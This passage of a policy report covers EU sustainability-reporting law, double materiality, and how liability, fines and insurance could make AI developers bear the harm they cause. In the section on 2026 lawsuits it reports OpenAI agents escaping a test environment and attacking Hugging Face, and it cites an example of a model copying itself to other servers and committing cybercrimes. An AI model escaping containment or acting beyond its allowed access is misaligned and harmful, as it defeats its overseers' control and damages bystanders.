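Insurance Europe considered the new standard unnecessary because the EU had already strengthened its rules on sustainability risk in August 2022. The stronger rules come from Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1256, which added Article 275a to the detailed rules under Solvency II. Article 275a contains the clearest instruction in insurance law to look at harm caused by the firm. It requires insurers to take into account the potential long-term impact of their investment strategy and decisions on sustainability factors, which EU law defines as environmental, social and employee matters, human rights, and the fight against corruption and bribery.

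Insurers therefore have a duty to consider the impact of their investments, and its wording does not limit it to effects that will cost them money. But the duty appears in an article on managing investment risks, as part of that task. On a narrow reading, an insurer need consider the damage its investments do only because that damage might cause the insurer a loss, as in EIOPA's draft on the sustainability plans. The wording also allows a broader reading, in which the impact matters for its own sake, but the duty's place in the rules favours the narrow one.

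Even on the broader reading, the duty is light. Article 275a sets no method for measuring impact, no level of harm that an insurer must avoid and no requirement to publish what it finds. Where relevant, the investment strategy must reflect customers' preferences about sustainability, which gives some influence to policyholders but none to people who live beside a mine the insurer invests in. The duty also covers only investments, so Article 275a requires an insurer to consider the effects of buying a coal company's bonds but not of insuring the company. The insurer can still buy the bonds after concluding that this will do lasting damage to the climate, for example because it expects the company to repay them before climate policy tightens.

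## How does double materiality make a company report the harm it causes?

An insurer that concludes under Article 275a that its investments do lasting damage does not have to publish that conclusion. EU company law is stricter, because the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires the largest companies, including insurers, to publish a sustainability statement in their management report every year. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) determine what the statement must contain. The European Commission adopts these standards on the advice of EFRAG, a non-profit association specialising in company reporting. The rules on double materiality are in the general standard, and EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026) reproduces the version revised this year.

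### How a company scores harms and financial risks

A company usually starts with its impacts on people and the environment. It must consider its operations, products, suppliers, customers and other business partners, including those it has no contract with. For example, a manufacturer must consider child labour at the mine that produces its cobalt, even if it buys the metal through a trader and a smelter.

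The company then judges the severity of each harm by its scale, scope and irremediable character. Scale is how serious the harm is. Scope is how widespread it is, which for harm to people can mean the number affected. Irremediable character is the extent to which the people or the environment could not be restored to their earlier state. Any one of these can make a harm severe, so a single death can be severe even though its scope is small.

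If the harm has already happened, the company judges whether it is material by its severity alone. If the harm might happen, the company considers both severity and likelihood. For possible harm to human rights, however, severity "takes precedence over" likelihood. ESRS 1 does not explain how to apply this rule, but presumably a company cannot dismiss a deadly accident merely because it is improbable.

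The standard does not prescribe a formula, and a company may use qualitative judgement instead of scores. A company that uses scores could take *S* as the highest of a harm's three severity scores, *q* as the probability of the harm and *t* as the company's threshold. An actual harm would then be material if *S* ≥ *t*, and a potential harm if *qS* ≥ *t*. But a potential human rights harm would be material if *S* ≥ *t*, however small *q* is.

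A company gets credit for precautions only if they are already in place and it can reasonably assume they work. TPC's written procedure for flushing its pipes would have earned no credit, because TPC did not follow it. After an oil spill, containing the oil reduces the severity the company reports for that year, but repairing the damage does not. A company also cannot subtract the good it does from the harm it causes, for instance by counting a wind farm against a coal mine.

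The financial test covers sustainability matters that could materially influence the company's results, cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital in the short, medium or long term. The company judges materiality by the likelihood and size of the effect. Some of these risks come from the company's own impacts, such as lawsuits from neighbours harmed by its pollution. Others come from resources the company depends on, such as water, or from outside events, such as storms and new regulations. A loss can be material without threatening the company's survival, since investors care about much smaller losses than those that would ruin an insurer.

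A matter that passes either test is material. Under ESRS 1, impacts can be material "irrespective of whether they are financially material". The company must then decide which details to publish by asking what could influence its readers' decisions. Its readers include investors and lenders, but also trade unions, business partners and campaign groups. The company must normally leave out details that would not matter to any of them.

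### An insurer that covers and invests in coal

A hypothetical insurer has 3,000 employees, €4 billion in yearly premiums and own funds of €3 billion. It insures ten coal-fired power stations and owns €200 million of bonds issued by the companies that run them. The stations emit 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. One of them stores wet ash behind a dam, above a village of 2,000 people.

These harms count as the insurer's impacts even though it burns no coal itself. ESRS 1 gives the example of a lender whose borrower contaminates land and water in breach of agreed environmental standards, and holding a company's bonds is much like lending to it. The standard has no example about insurance policies, but it covers impacts connected with a company's services. The test is whether the emissions are connected with the insurer's business, not whether the insurer caused them, so they count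 even if the stations would run without its help.

Suppose the insurer scores severity from 1 to 5 and sets its threshold *t* at 3. It gives the emissions 4 for scale, 5 for scope because they warm the whole planet, and 5 for irremediable character because much of the gas will stay in the air for centuries. The insurer doesn't consider likelihood, because the stations are already emitting the gas. The emissions are therefore material.

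A collapse would kill people, so the dam scores 5 for scale and for irremediable character, but it scores only 2 for scope. Engineers put the chance of a collapse in the next ten years at 1%, so *qS* is 0.05, far below the threshold. Under the ordinary rule, the insurer could ignore the dam. But a collapse would threaten the villagers' lives and homes, and if the insurer treats this as a human rights harm, severity takes precedence over likelihood and the dam is material too.

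The insurer's financial test has a threshold of €150 million in losses, or 5% of its own funds. Its staff see a 30% chance that strict climate policy will halve the value of the bonds within ten years and end the coal insurance policies, which would otherwise earn €20 million in profit. The loss would be €120 million, which is below the threshold even before adjusting for its probability. The dam could cost the insurer at most €20 million, the limit of the station's liability policy.

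| Matter | Impact test | Financial test | Solvency assessment (ORSA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions of 40 million tonnes a year | Passes | No direct cost to the insurer | Does not appear |
| Possible collapse of the ash dam | Passes as a human rights harm | Fails, at €20 million | Up to €20 million, before legal costs and reinsurance |
| Strict climate policy | Not a harm that the insurer causes | Fails, at €120 million | A loss of €120 million in the scenario that keeps warming below 2°C |

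The ORSA would also include the claims the insurer expects from fires and breakdowns at the stations. The insurer would probably conclude, correctly, that the coal business does not endanger the company. It can reuse these figures in its sustainability statement, because ESRS 1 allows insurers to draw on their solvency rules when they assess financial materiality. It would have to collect new information about emissions and the village for the impact test.

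If the insurer owned €1 billion of the bonds, it could lose €520 million, or €156 million after multiplying by the 30% probability. The coal business would then also meet the test for financial materiality, though the stations would emit as much as before.

Double materiality shares one weakness with the solvency rules. The insurer could sell the bonds and cancel the policies, and the harm would disappear from its next statement even if the stations went on burning coal. A reader might also never learn about the village, because most insurers would report climate change as material anyway, and the revised standard lets a company reach that conclusion for a whole topic without assessing each harm. ESRS 1 forbids companies to hide material information by lumping things together, but the insurer is the first to judge whether it has done so.

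### Who the report is for

The EU has required large companies to report on some environmental and social matters since a 2014 directive on non-financial reporting. The Commission used the term "double materiality" in its 2019 guidelines on climate reporting, and the CSRD made the principle law in 2022. Impact reporting is older than these rules. The Global Reporting Initiative, an independent organisation founded in 1997, publishes voluntary standards for reporting a company's most significant impacts on the economy, the environment and people. ESRS 1 treats "most significant impacts" as another name for material impacts.

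The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), set up in 2021 by the foundation behind the international accounting standards, writes its standards for investors and lenders. They cover sustainability matters that could affect a company's prospects, and information is material if it could influence those readers' decisions. US securities law has a similar test. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) explains that a risk is material under that law if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold a security. American companies otherwise choose whether to put sustainability information in their financial reports, according to *Is the medium the message?* (2026).

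The investor test has practical advantages. Its readers all want to know roughly the same thing, and an auditor can compare a flood with a lawsuit in a common unit, money. The impact test requires a company to compare child labour with water pollution, for readers whose interests conflict. But the investor test counts harm to the villagers below the ash dam only if it also affects shareholders financially.

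Some supporters of the investor test reply, in Allmendinger and colleagues' summary, that harms to others eventually lead to fines, lawsuits or lost revenue for the company, so a report on financial risks will come to include them. If so, *r* in the notation used for Port Neches would rise towards 1 over time, and the two tests would eventually select the same matters. The disagreement would then be mainly about how early a company should report a harm.

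ESRS 1 includes part of this claim. It states that an impact can be financially material from the start or become so later, and that sustainability risks often result from negative impacts. But it keeps a separate impact test for harms that never reach the company's accounts. There is some evidence that sustainability matters differ in their financial effects. *Is the medium the message?* cites a 2016 study by Khan and colleagues, who used a list of financially material topics for each industry. Companies with good ratings on those topics performed significantly better than companies with poor ones, while ratings on the other topics made no such difference. The study measured companies' ratings rather than the harm they did, so it doesn't show how often harm becomes a cost, but it suggests that investors could safely ignore some topics.

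The EU and ISSB standards have nevertheless moved closer on financial materiality. EY's *EU Sustainability Developments* (2026) reports considerable efforts to match the wording of the revised ESRS to the ISSB's standards. A company still cannot assume that one report will satisfy both, because the EU allows some exemptions that the ISSB does not.

EFRAG's *ESRS para Ciertas Empresas de Fuera de la UE* (2026), a set of EU standards for large groups based outside Europe, uses only impact materiality. These groups would report how they affect people and the environment, but would not have to report how sustainability matters threaten their profits.

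### The law after the 2026 changes

According to Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026), the CSRD would originally have applied to any company that exceeded two of three limits: 250 employees, €50 million in turnover and €25 million in total assets. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), known as Omnibus I, restricts it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in net turnover. According to EY, this reduces the number of companies covered by more than 80%.

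The preamble to Omnibus I justifies the new limits by saying that the largest companies have the greatest environmental and social impact and can best afford to report. This may be true on average, but size is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular company is. The owner of the fertiliser depot in West, Texas, was a small business, and a European company of that size would not have to report.

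The timetable depends on the type of company:

- Large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees had to begin in 2025, with reports on 2024. Member states may exempt those below the new limits for 2025 and 2026, and from 2027 the duty no longer applies to them.
- Other companies above the new limits must report on 2027, and will publish in 2028.
- Groups from outside the EU must report on 2028, and will publish in 2029, if they have had more than €450 million in EU turnover in each of the last two years and have an EU subsidiary or branch with more than €200 million.

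The EU published the revised standards on 21 September 2026, and they were due to enter into force on 10 November, according to Forvis Mazars' *Navigating the revised ESRS* (2026). Companies must use them for 2027 and may use them for 2026. EFRAG's proposed text cut the number of mandatory datapoints (the individual items a company must report) by 61%, according to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026).

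The materiality assessment is also simpler. A company may decide whether a topic is material based on its line of business and where it operates, and need only examine individual harms if the answer is unclear. It can rely on information available "without undue cost or effort", including industry or regional averages instead of data from its own suppliers. It must check every year for significant changes, but need not repeat the assessment if there are none.

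These shortcuts save the most work where a company resembles its competitors, but they are riskier where it differs, since an industry average will not show that one supplier's dam is cracking. ESRS 1 partly reduces this risk by requiring a company to look more closely at local conditions that could change its conclusion.

Omnibus I also lets companies omit trade secrets, classified information and, in exceptional cases, facts that would seriously damage their commercial position. Suppliers and customers with no more than 1,000 employees can refuse requests for information beyond what a short voluntary standard covers.

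An independent auditor or other approved firm must still check each statement, but only to the level of "limited assurance", which means the firm does less work than in an audit of the accounts and reports only whether it has come across signs of a material error. The EU had planned to require the stricter "reasonable assurance" if a study found it feasible, but Omnibus I dropped the plan to avoid the cost. The Commission has until 1 July 2027 to adopt a common standard for limited assurance, so for now auditors in different countries may check different things.

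### Which harms companies found material

EFRAG's *State of Play 2025* (2025) surveys 656 statements for the 2024 financial year, and *State of Play 2026* (2026) surveys 905 for 2025. In each year, companies found an average of 6.4 of the ten standard topics material. The table shows the share of companies that found each of six topics material.

| Topic | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 98% | 99% |
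| Own workforce | 99% | 99% |
| Business conduct | 93% | 95% |
| Workers in the value chain | 63% | 68% |
| Consumers and end-users | 68% | 64% |
| Affected communities | 30% | 31% |

Companies judged communities to be a material topic about half as often as consumers or suppliers' workers, and less than a third as often as their own staff. The gap also appeared among the 554 companies in both surveys, though the share that judged communities material rose from 30% to 34%. Companies reported even less often on some of the rights of people with little power over a company. In the first year, fewer than 5% reported on communities' civil and political rights or on the rights of indigenous peoples.

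The gap does not prove that companies overlooked anyone. Nearly every company has employees, but a software firm may have little effect on the people who live near its offices. A topic can also be material because of a financial risk or a benefit, so the percentages do not measure harm alone. For example, companies reported an average of 2.4 positive and 2.5 negative impacts on their own workforce. Temporary exemptions do not explain the gap. Some companies can postpone their full reporting on communities, but they must still summarise the topic if it is material, as the trade association European Outdoor Group points out.

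How companies gathered their evidence is more concerning. In the first year, 97% consulted people inside the company, mainly employees, and about 70% consulted customers, but only 30% consulted communities and 33% consulted non-governmental organisations. Companies that do not consult communities could plausibly find it easier to conclude that they do them no serious harm, but the surveys do not show whether the companies that skipped this consultation were the ones that found communities immaterial.

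Companies also reported very few severe human rights incidents. EFRAG examined 50 of the first-year statements by hand. Of these companies, 78% disclosed whether such incidents had occurred in their own operations, and only 5% of those (about two companies) reported any. A third disclosed this for workers in their value chain, and a tenth of those (again about two companies) reported an incident. The low numbers may partly reflect good conduct, but a company can report only the incidents it learns about from staff, suppliers and complaint lines.

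EFRAG used generative AI to read the statements and checked samples of the results by hand. It collected the statements in April each year, so countries where companies publish later are under-represented. EFRAG also drafted the standards, so it has an interest in how well they appear to work.

There is still little independent evidence. Nahrstedt (2026) coded the assessments of 241 large listed EU companies by hand, because most earlier research had inferred what was material from a company's industry. In *The Transition to an Impact-Based Approach in Sustainability and Financial Reporting*, Tarakcıoğlu Altınay and Sardoğan studied the first 100 companies to report and found that they interpreted double materiality in quite different ways, which makes their reports hard to compare. In *Reporting on double materiality assessment*, Vincent, Morlat and colleagues thought the reporting of 15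 large French companies had improved significantly, but they also found problems.

Allmendinger and colleagues note that none of the ten topics deals specifically with AI. A company whose AI products do significant harm must still report that harm, because ESRS 1 requires companies to add any material topic that the standards do not cover. But the company would have to identify the topic and choose the measures itself.

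### Cost, subjective thresholds and the missing duty to act

Complaints about cost had the most effect on the law. The preamble to Omnibus I quotes a report on European competitiveness that called the sustainability rules "a major source of regulatory burden". The first statements averaged 115 pages, and the longest had about 440. The average fell to 95 pages in the second year, mostly because the sample of companies changed. Among companies in both surveys, it fell from 108 to 103.

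EFRAG estimated that its revised text would save companies €3.7 billion between 2027 and 2031, or about €4.7 billion including savings for their suppliers and customers. EY expects the reporting work to fall by much less than the number of datapoints, because many of the deleted items were duplicates or small details. EFRAG found the benefits to readers too difficult to quantify, so the EU had no estimate of what readers would lose to weigh against the companies' savings. This probably made it easier to cut the rules.

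Defenders of the rules reply that voluntary reports would be cheaper but less trustworthy. Kerstin Lopatta, who chairs EFRAG's sustainability reporting board, says mandatory reporting rests on the argument that transparency "must be required to be reliable". A company that chooses its own topics has an incentive to describe its solar panels at length and leave out its ash dam.

That temptation remains under the rules because the company sets its own thresholds. The coal insurer could have raised *t*, given the dam a lower score for scale, or decided that a collapse would not be a human rights matter. Practice varies by country. Spanish companies reported an average of 44.4 impacts, risks and opportunities in the second year, compared with 30 across the sample. Differences in industry may explain some of the gap, but it resembles the unexplained differences EIOPA found in insurers' judgements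 about climate risk.

A company must be able to defend its choices about which topics are material. EY advises companies to document their reasons, and expects particular scrutiny when a company decides that a topic common in its industry is not material. Having to defend these choices constrains companies on obvious topics, where a reader can compare one company with another. The constraint is much weaker for a danger that only the company knows about, particularly as the auditor gives only limited assurance.

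The more fundamental objection is that a company can report a serious harm and carry on causing it. Under ESRS 1, the standards "do not mandate behaviour" except in reporting. In the second year, companies had an average of 6.4 material topics and measurable targets for only 3.3 of them. The coal insurer would still comply fully if it published the emissions and the danger to the village and then renewed every policy.

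Publicity can still change behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on American mines, where injuries declined after the law required operators to include safety records in their reports to investors. Mines are a favourable case, though, because anyone can count injuries and compare operators. An insurer's share of responsibility for a power station's pollution is harder to determine. Allmendinger and colleagues also point out that disclosure holds a company to account only if someone who reads it can impose consequences.

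The EU put the duty to act in a separate law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. According to the European Commission, the directive aims for companies to take "appropriate measures" to identify and address harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations and value chains. But Omnibus I narrowed this law as well. According to the National Law Review, it now applies only to companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in turnover. The coal insurer has enough turnover but only 3,000 employees, so it must report the danger to the village, but this law does not require it to address that danger.

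## Does harm to others come back to the firm as a cost?

The coal insurer would probably treat the ash dam differently if it expected to pay for a collapse. If lawsuits, fines and lost business made every company pay in full for the harm it caused, preventing harm would save the company money, and a careful assessment of risk to the firm would also cover harm to everyone else. Lawmakers could then ask an AI developer what threatens its finances, as they ask insurers, and rely on its self-interest to prevent harm to others.

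### How harm becomes a cost

Suppose a chatbot's bad medical advice injures 1,000 users, who lose an average of €200,000 each, or €200 million in total. If they recover €150 million in court, and the developer loses another €60 million in profit because other users leave, the harm has cost the developer €210 million, slightly more than the victims lost before compensation. Its insurer will probably also charge more next year. A developer that foresees this will spend money on better medical answers, even if its managers care only about profit.

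To forecast such costs, the developer has to study whom its product could hurt, how badly, and how likely those people are to sue. It therefore learns much of what an impact assessment would show, and it has a financial reason to act on those findings.

Harm to customers can reduce a firm's revenue even if no one sues. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) points out that people will pay less for a product they expect to hurt them, so a firm can charge more by making the product safer. This incentive depends on what customers know about the danger, and it doesn't protect people who never bought the product.

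### The 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI

American states have begun to bring large claims against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Florida sued in June 2026. Its claims are based on negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and consumer law, and it seeks up to $10,000 for each violation, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026).

Eight more states filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main allegation is that the company made false claims about safety. The states say that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence and gave dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. On the same day, a litigation group that had already brought a dozen suits filed four more for private individuals.

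California followed on 16 November with a suit against OpenAI over an incident in July. The company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the return of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the alleged violations. The state also wants court orders to make OpenAI change its practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

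The California case supports the argument well because the attack seems to have done limited damage. Hugging Face said the intruders reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data. A state can evidently try to make a company pay for endangering the public even when the victims lose little.

The size of the penalties is very hard to predict, though. The complaint mentions more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. If it instead counted a violation for each of a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. A company entering this lawsuit in its risk register would have to choose between estimates that differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

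The courts have yet to decide any of these claims, but a settlement in August shows how much the states can obtain. Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by nearly every state over teenagers' addiction to social media, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction* (2026). The payments will be spread over a decade, according to China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026). Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports that Meta also urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. A firm that has to bear a cost would want its rivals to bear it too, so one settlement can affect a whole industry.

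It is unclear what share of the harm Meta will pay for, since that would require an estimate of all the harm the addiction has done to teenagers and their families. Most of the claims against Meta and OpenAI also concern people who used the product, whom a court can identify and who could have stopped using it. Hugging Face, by contrast, was a bystander harmed while OpenAI was testing its agents. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market pressure gives firms much less reason to prevent accidents of this kind. One of Trout's examples, published before the July attack, is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes.

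### When the harm is larger than the firm

As at Port Neches, *p* is the yearly probability of a harm and *H* its size in money. Let *s* be the share of *H* that courts, regulators and markets charge to the firm, and *E* the firm's net assets, or what it owns minus what it owes. Society expects to lose *pH* a year. The firm can lose no more than it has, so it expects to lose

*p* × min(*sH*, *E*),

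where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. The formula adapts one of Shavell's, which has no *s* because it assumes that the law charges the whole harm to whoever caused it. The share that the firm actually bears, *r* in the earlier notation, is min(*sH*, *E*) divided by *H*.

Suppose a developer has net assets of €50 billion and a 0.1% chance each year of causing €500 billion of harm, and the law would hold it liable for 20% of that harm. Society's expected loss is €500 million a year. The developer would owe €100 billion but could pay only €50 billion, so its own expected loss is €50 million a year. The table keeps *p*, *s* and *E* the same and changes only the size of the harm.

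| Harm (*H*) | Society's expected yearly loss | Developer's expected yearly loss | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 billion | €10 million | €2 million | 20% |
| €250 billion | €250 million | €50 million | 20% |
| €500 billion | €500 million | €50 million | 10% |
| €5 trillion | €5 billion | €50 million | 1% |

The developer's expected loss stops growing once the harm reaches €250 billion (*E* divided by *s*). Including the developer's own direct losses, such as a wrecked data centre, would not change this, because they would come out of the same €50 billion.

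On these figures, a measure that cost €100 million a year and halved the probability of the €500 billion catastrophe would save society €250 million a year on average. It would save the developer €25 million, so a board that looked only at the company's finances would reject it. A measure that halved the size of the catastrophe would save society the same amount but save the developer nothing, because €250 billion of harm would still ruin the company.

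*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) distinguishes caps on what a firm pays (*E* in the formula) from proportional reductions (*s*). A firm that pays 20% of every loss still saves money whenever it makes an accident less harmful. When a loss would exceed the cap, however, the firm saves money only if it makes the accident less likely or reduces the loss to below the cap.

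Insurers' capital rules would not require a developer that faced no other risk to hold capital against this catastrophe either. Their 1-in-200 standard requires enough capital to cover losses in 99.5% of years, and a developer exposed only to a 1-in-1,000 event would lose nothing in 99.9% of years. Ten independent dangers of the same kind would require capital, because the chance of at least one happening in a given year would be about 1%, above the 0.5% that the standard allows.

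An ORSA may go beyond the capital standard, and a developer that ran a good reverse stress test would probably identify the catastrophe. But the developer would record its own loss of €50 billion. Once the board knew that the event would ruin the company, it would have no financial reason to ask whether the public would lose €500 billion or €5 trillion.

Regulators who set limits to protect the public directly often choose much smaller probabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable if it exceeds 1 in 10,000 per plant each year.

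### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders it to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear power station. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the company can lose only its $100 million. It may therefore build a station that is not worth the risk to society, and then spend too little on running it safely.

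Such a company also has little reason to buy liability insurance. The AI developer in the example could owe €100 billion but lose only €50 billion, so half the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the victims would otherwise bear.

Companies can also sometimes reduce how much they have to lose by shielding assets from liability, as Shavell notes. A developer might put its most dangerous experiments in a subsidiary that owns little, or pay out its profits to shareholders every year. Courts can respond by holding a parent company liable for its subsidiary, and prosecutors can threaten managers with prison, which frightens them even when their company has nothing left to lose. Florida's suit names both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants.

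There is evidence that firms respond to these incentives. Trout cites research on environmental liability, including Boomhower's 2019 study of bankruptcy and insurance in drilling, as strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect and a sign that compulsory insurance can help. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has a professional interest in insurance, but the drilling research is independent of that interest.

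Large companies may also expect a government to rescue them after a disaster. This expectation has the same effect as a lower *E*, because it limits what the owners could lose.

### Harm that nobody can claim for

Even a rich firm may pay nothing for harm it causes, because nobody can prove a claim against it. Suppose terrorists have a 1% chance each year of carrying out a biological attack that does €500 billion of damage, and a new AI model raises this to 1.1%. The model adds €500 million a year to society's expected loss. Yet if an attack occurs, there is only about a 1 in 11 chance that it happened because of the model. In an ordinary American civil case, the victims must show that the model more likely than not caused the attack, so without further evidence about the attack they would always lose, and *s* would be zero.

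Other harms are spread too thinly for anyone to bring a claim. If AI-written fraud costs 100 million people €5 each, the total is €500 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over €5. People not yet born cannot sue, and a catastrophe severe enough to disrupt the courts would make it hard for anybody to collect.

A state can sometimes sue in place of the missing claimants. California's nuisance claim relies on a law that protects rights shared by a whole community, so the attorney general doesn't need to find one person who suffered a large loss. But the penalties California seeks under its consumer law are up to $2,500 per violation, and neither that amount nor the number of violations is necessarily related to *H*.

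### A $1 million fine and a trillion-dollar company

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That equals about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

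Revenue is an imperfect yardstick, since Anthropic made an operating loss in the same quarter. A fine that is small compared with the company can also deter it, provided that the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds what the company saves by breaking the rule. Writing an incident report costs very little, but an honest report could cost a developer far more than a $1 million fine by driving away customers or inviting a lawsuit. A developer that weighed only the money would then prefer to risk the fine.

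However, companies this large can pay for moderate harms. Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It could pay for $10 billion of harm by selling new shares equal to about 0.6% of its value. A developer like this is therefore not judgment-proof for moderate harms, and the gap between its costs and society's comes almost entirely from *s*. Trout likewise thinks that the judgment-proof problem matters for rich firms only in large catastrophes.

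If the developer in the example had €1.5 trillion to lose instead of €50 billion, it could pay in full the €100 billion it would owe after the €500 billion catastrophe. Its expected loss would rise from €50 million to €100 million a year. But if the €1.5 trillion were the company's market value, much of it would consist of profits that investors expect in future. A catastrophe that led governments to ban the company's products could destroy those profits just as the victims began to claim.

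### Which remedies would close the gap?

The table shows how two remedies would change the hypothetical developer's expected cost from the €500 billion catastrophe when *E* is €50 billion. Society's expected loss is €500 million in every row. The insurance rows assume that the premium equals the insurer's expected payments and that the insurer could pay.

| Rule | Developer's expected yearly cost |
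|---|---|
| The law charges 20% of the harm | €50 million |
| The law charges 100% of the harm | €50 million |
| The law charges 20%, and insurance for the full amount is compulsory | €100 million |
| The law charges 100%, and insurance for the full amount is compulsory | €500 million |

Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. Victims do not have to prove carelessness, so *s* rises. This closes the gap for a harm of €10 billion if the victims can identify the firm and the court awards their whole loss. Strict liability alone achieves nothing for a harm of €500 billion, because the developer would lose its €50 billion with or without it.

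Shavell (1986) found that a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took too little care, can work better than strict liability for firms that cannot pay. Suppose the precaution that halves *p* costs €40 million a year. Under strict liability, it would reduce the developer's expected payments by €25 million, so the developer would not buy it. Under a negligence rule, it would remove the developer's liability altogether, which is worth €50 million, so the developer would buy it. But a court has to know which precautions to demand, which is difficult when the technology changes every few months. A careful developer would also pay nothing for the accidents that still happened, so it would have too little reason to avoid the most dangerous projects.

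Punitive damages, which exceed the victims' loss, can make up for the cases in which a firm escapes liability. If courts hold a developer liable for only one accident in five, they can charge it five times the harm in that one. But if the developer can pay at most €50 billion, this method fails for any harm above €10 billion, even though the developer could pay ordinary damages for harms of up to €50 billion. A €20 billion accident, for example, would require an award of €100 billion. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for especially bad conduct.

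Compulsory insurance is a more direct remedy for the inability to pay. The developer could never pay €500 billion after a catastrophe, but it might well be able to afford a premium of €500 million a year. Shavell (2005) concludes that full compulsory cover is desirable for firms that endanger outsiders if insurers can observe how careful the firms are. An insurer that could observe this would reduce the premium by €250 million when the developer halved *p*, so the developer would spend €100 million on the precaution.

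If insurers cannot observe how careful a developer is, the same law can weaken its incentive to take care. Its premium would stay the same whatever it did, and with full cover it would lose nothing if harm occurred. Without insurance, it would have spent up to €25 million a year to halve the risk. Shavell's alternative is to require firms to own a minimum amount of assets before they may engage in the activity. This keeps their own money at stake, but a requirement equal to the full harm would exclude many firms whose work is worth the risk.

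The insurer must also be able to pay. Suppose that an insurer with own funds of €3 billion sold the developer cover for €500 billion. The insurer too would be judgment-proof, and competition could push the premium down to €3 million, or 0.1% of the €3 billion it could lose. On its own, a policy against a 1-in-1,000 event would not raise the insurer's capital requirement. The insurer's ORSA should reveal the problem, but the supervisor would have to stop the sale.

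Trout proposes a narrower mandate that would encourage a specialised insurer, ideally one owned by its policyholders, to cover the few major developers for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The mandate would bar developers from relying on pure captives, which would leave the risk within their own corporate group. Trout limits the approach to accidents because people cannot insure against harm they intend to cause.

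A government could also tax the risk itself, an option that Shavell compares with liability in a survey of accident law. A yearly tax of *pH* would cost the developer €500 million. Because nobody would have to sue, the tax would cover even the biological attack that no victim could trace to a model. It would encourage precautions only if the government lowered it whenever *p* fell. The tax, like the premium, therefore depends on an estimate of *p*, and Koessler and colleagues judged in 2024 that estimates of AI risk were still highly unreliable.

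Fines tied to revenue need less information. A 3% fine would come to about $2 billion for a company with $68 billion in yearly revenue, which is four times Anthropic's latest quarter. A $100 million precaution would then save the company money on average if omitting it carried more than a 5% chance of a fine. A regulator can impose such a fine before anyone gets hurt, and the amount grows with the company. But a small developer with a very dangerous model would face only a small fine, because the amount depends on revenue rather than harm. Fines also work only where a rule already sets out what the company must do, so a regulator that cannot specify the right precaution cannot fine a company for omitting it.

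## What do companies leave out when they report only risks to themselves?

If harming others usually cost companies money, their risk reports to investors would cover most of the kinds of harm they do. American law makes it possible to check this, because companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must publish an annual filing that lists the risks material to investors, and they update the list during the year. In November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues compared these lists with harm that AI systems had already done.

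### Matching incidents with filings

The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. They identified the companies that provided or used each system and looked for their SEC filings. They excluded about three quarters of the incidents because none of the companies involved was registered with the SEC, and another 329 for lack of a suitable filing before or after the incident. This left 1,901 incidents.

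A company cannot describe an accident before it happens, so the study compared kinds of harm. It used the 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which include discrimination, false information and the concentration of power. Language models assigned each incident one type, then labelled every passage about AI in the companies' lists of risks with the types it mentioned. A type counted as disclosed if the company mentioned it even once. The researchers checked the filings in force when the incident began and then the company's next regular filing. They also counted it as disclosure if the company reported the incident itself in a separate notice.

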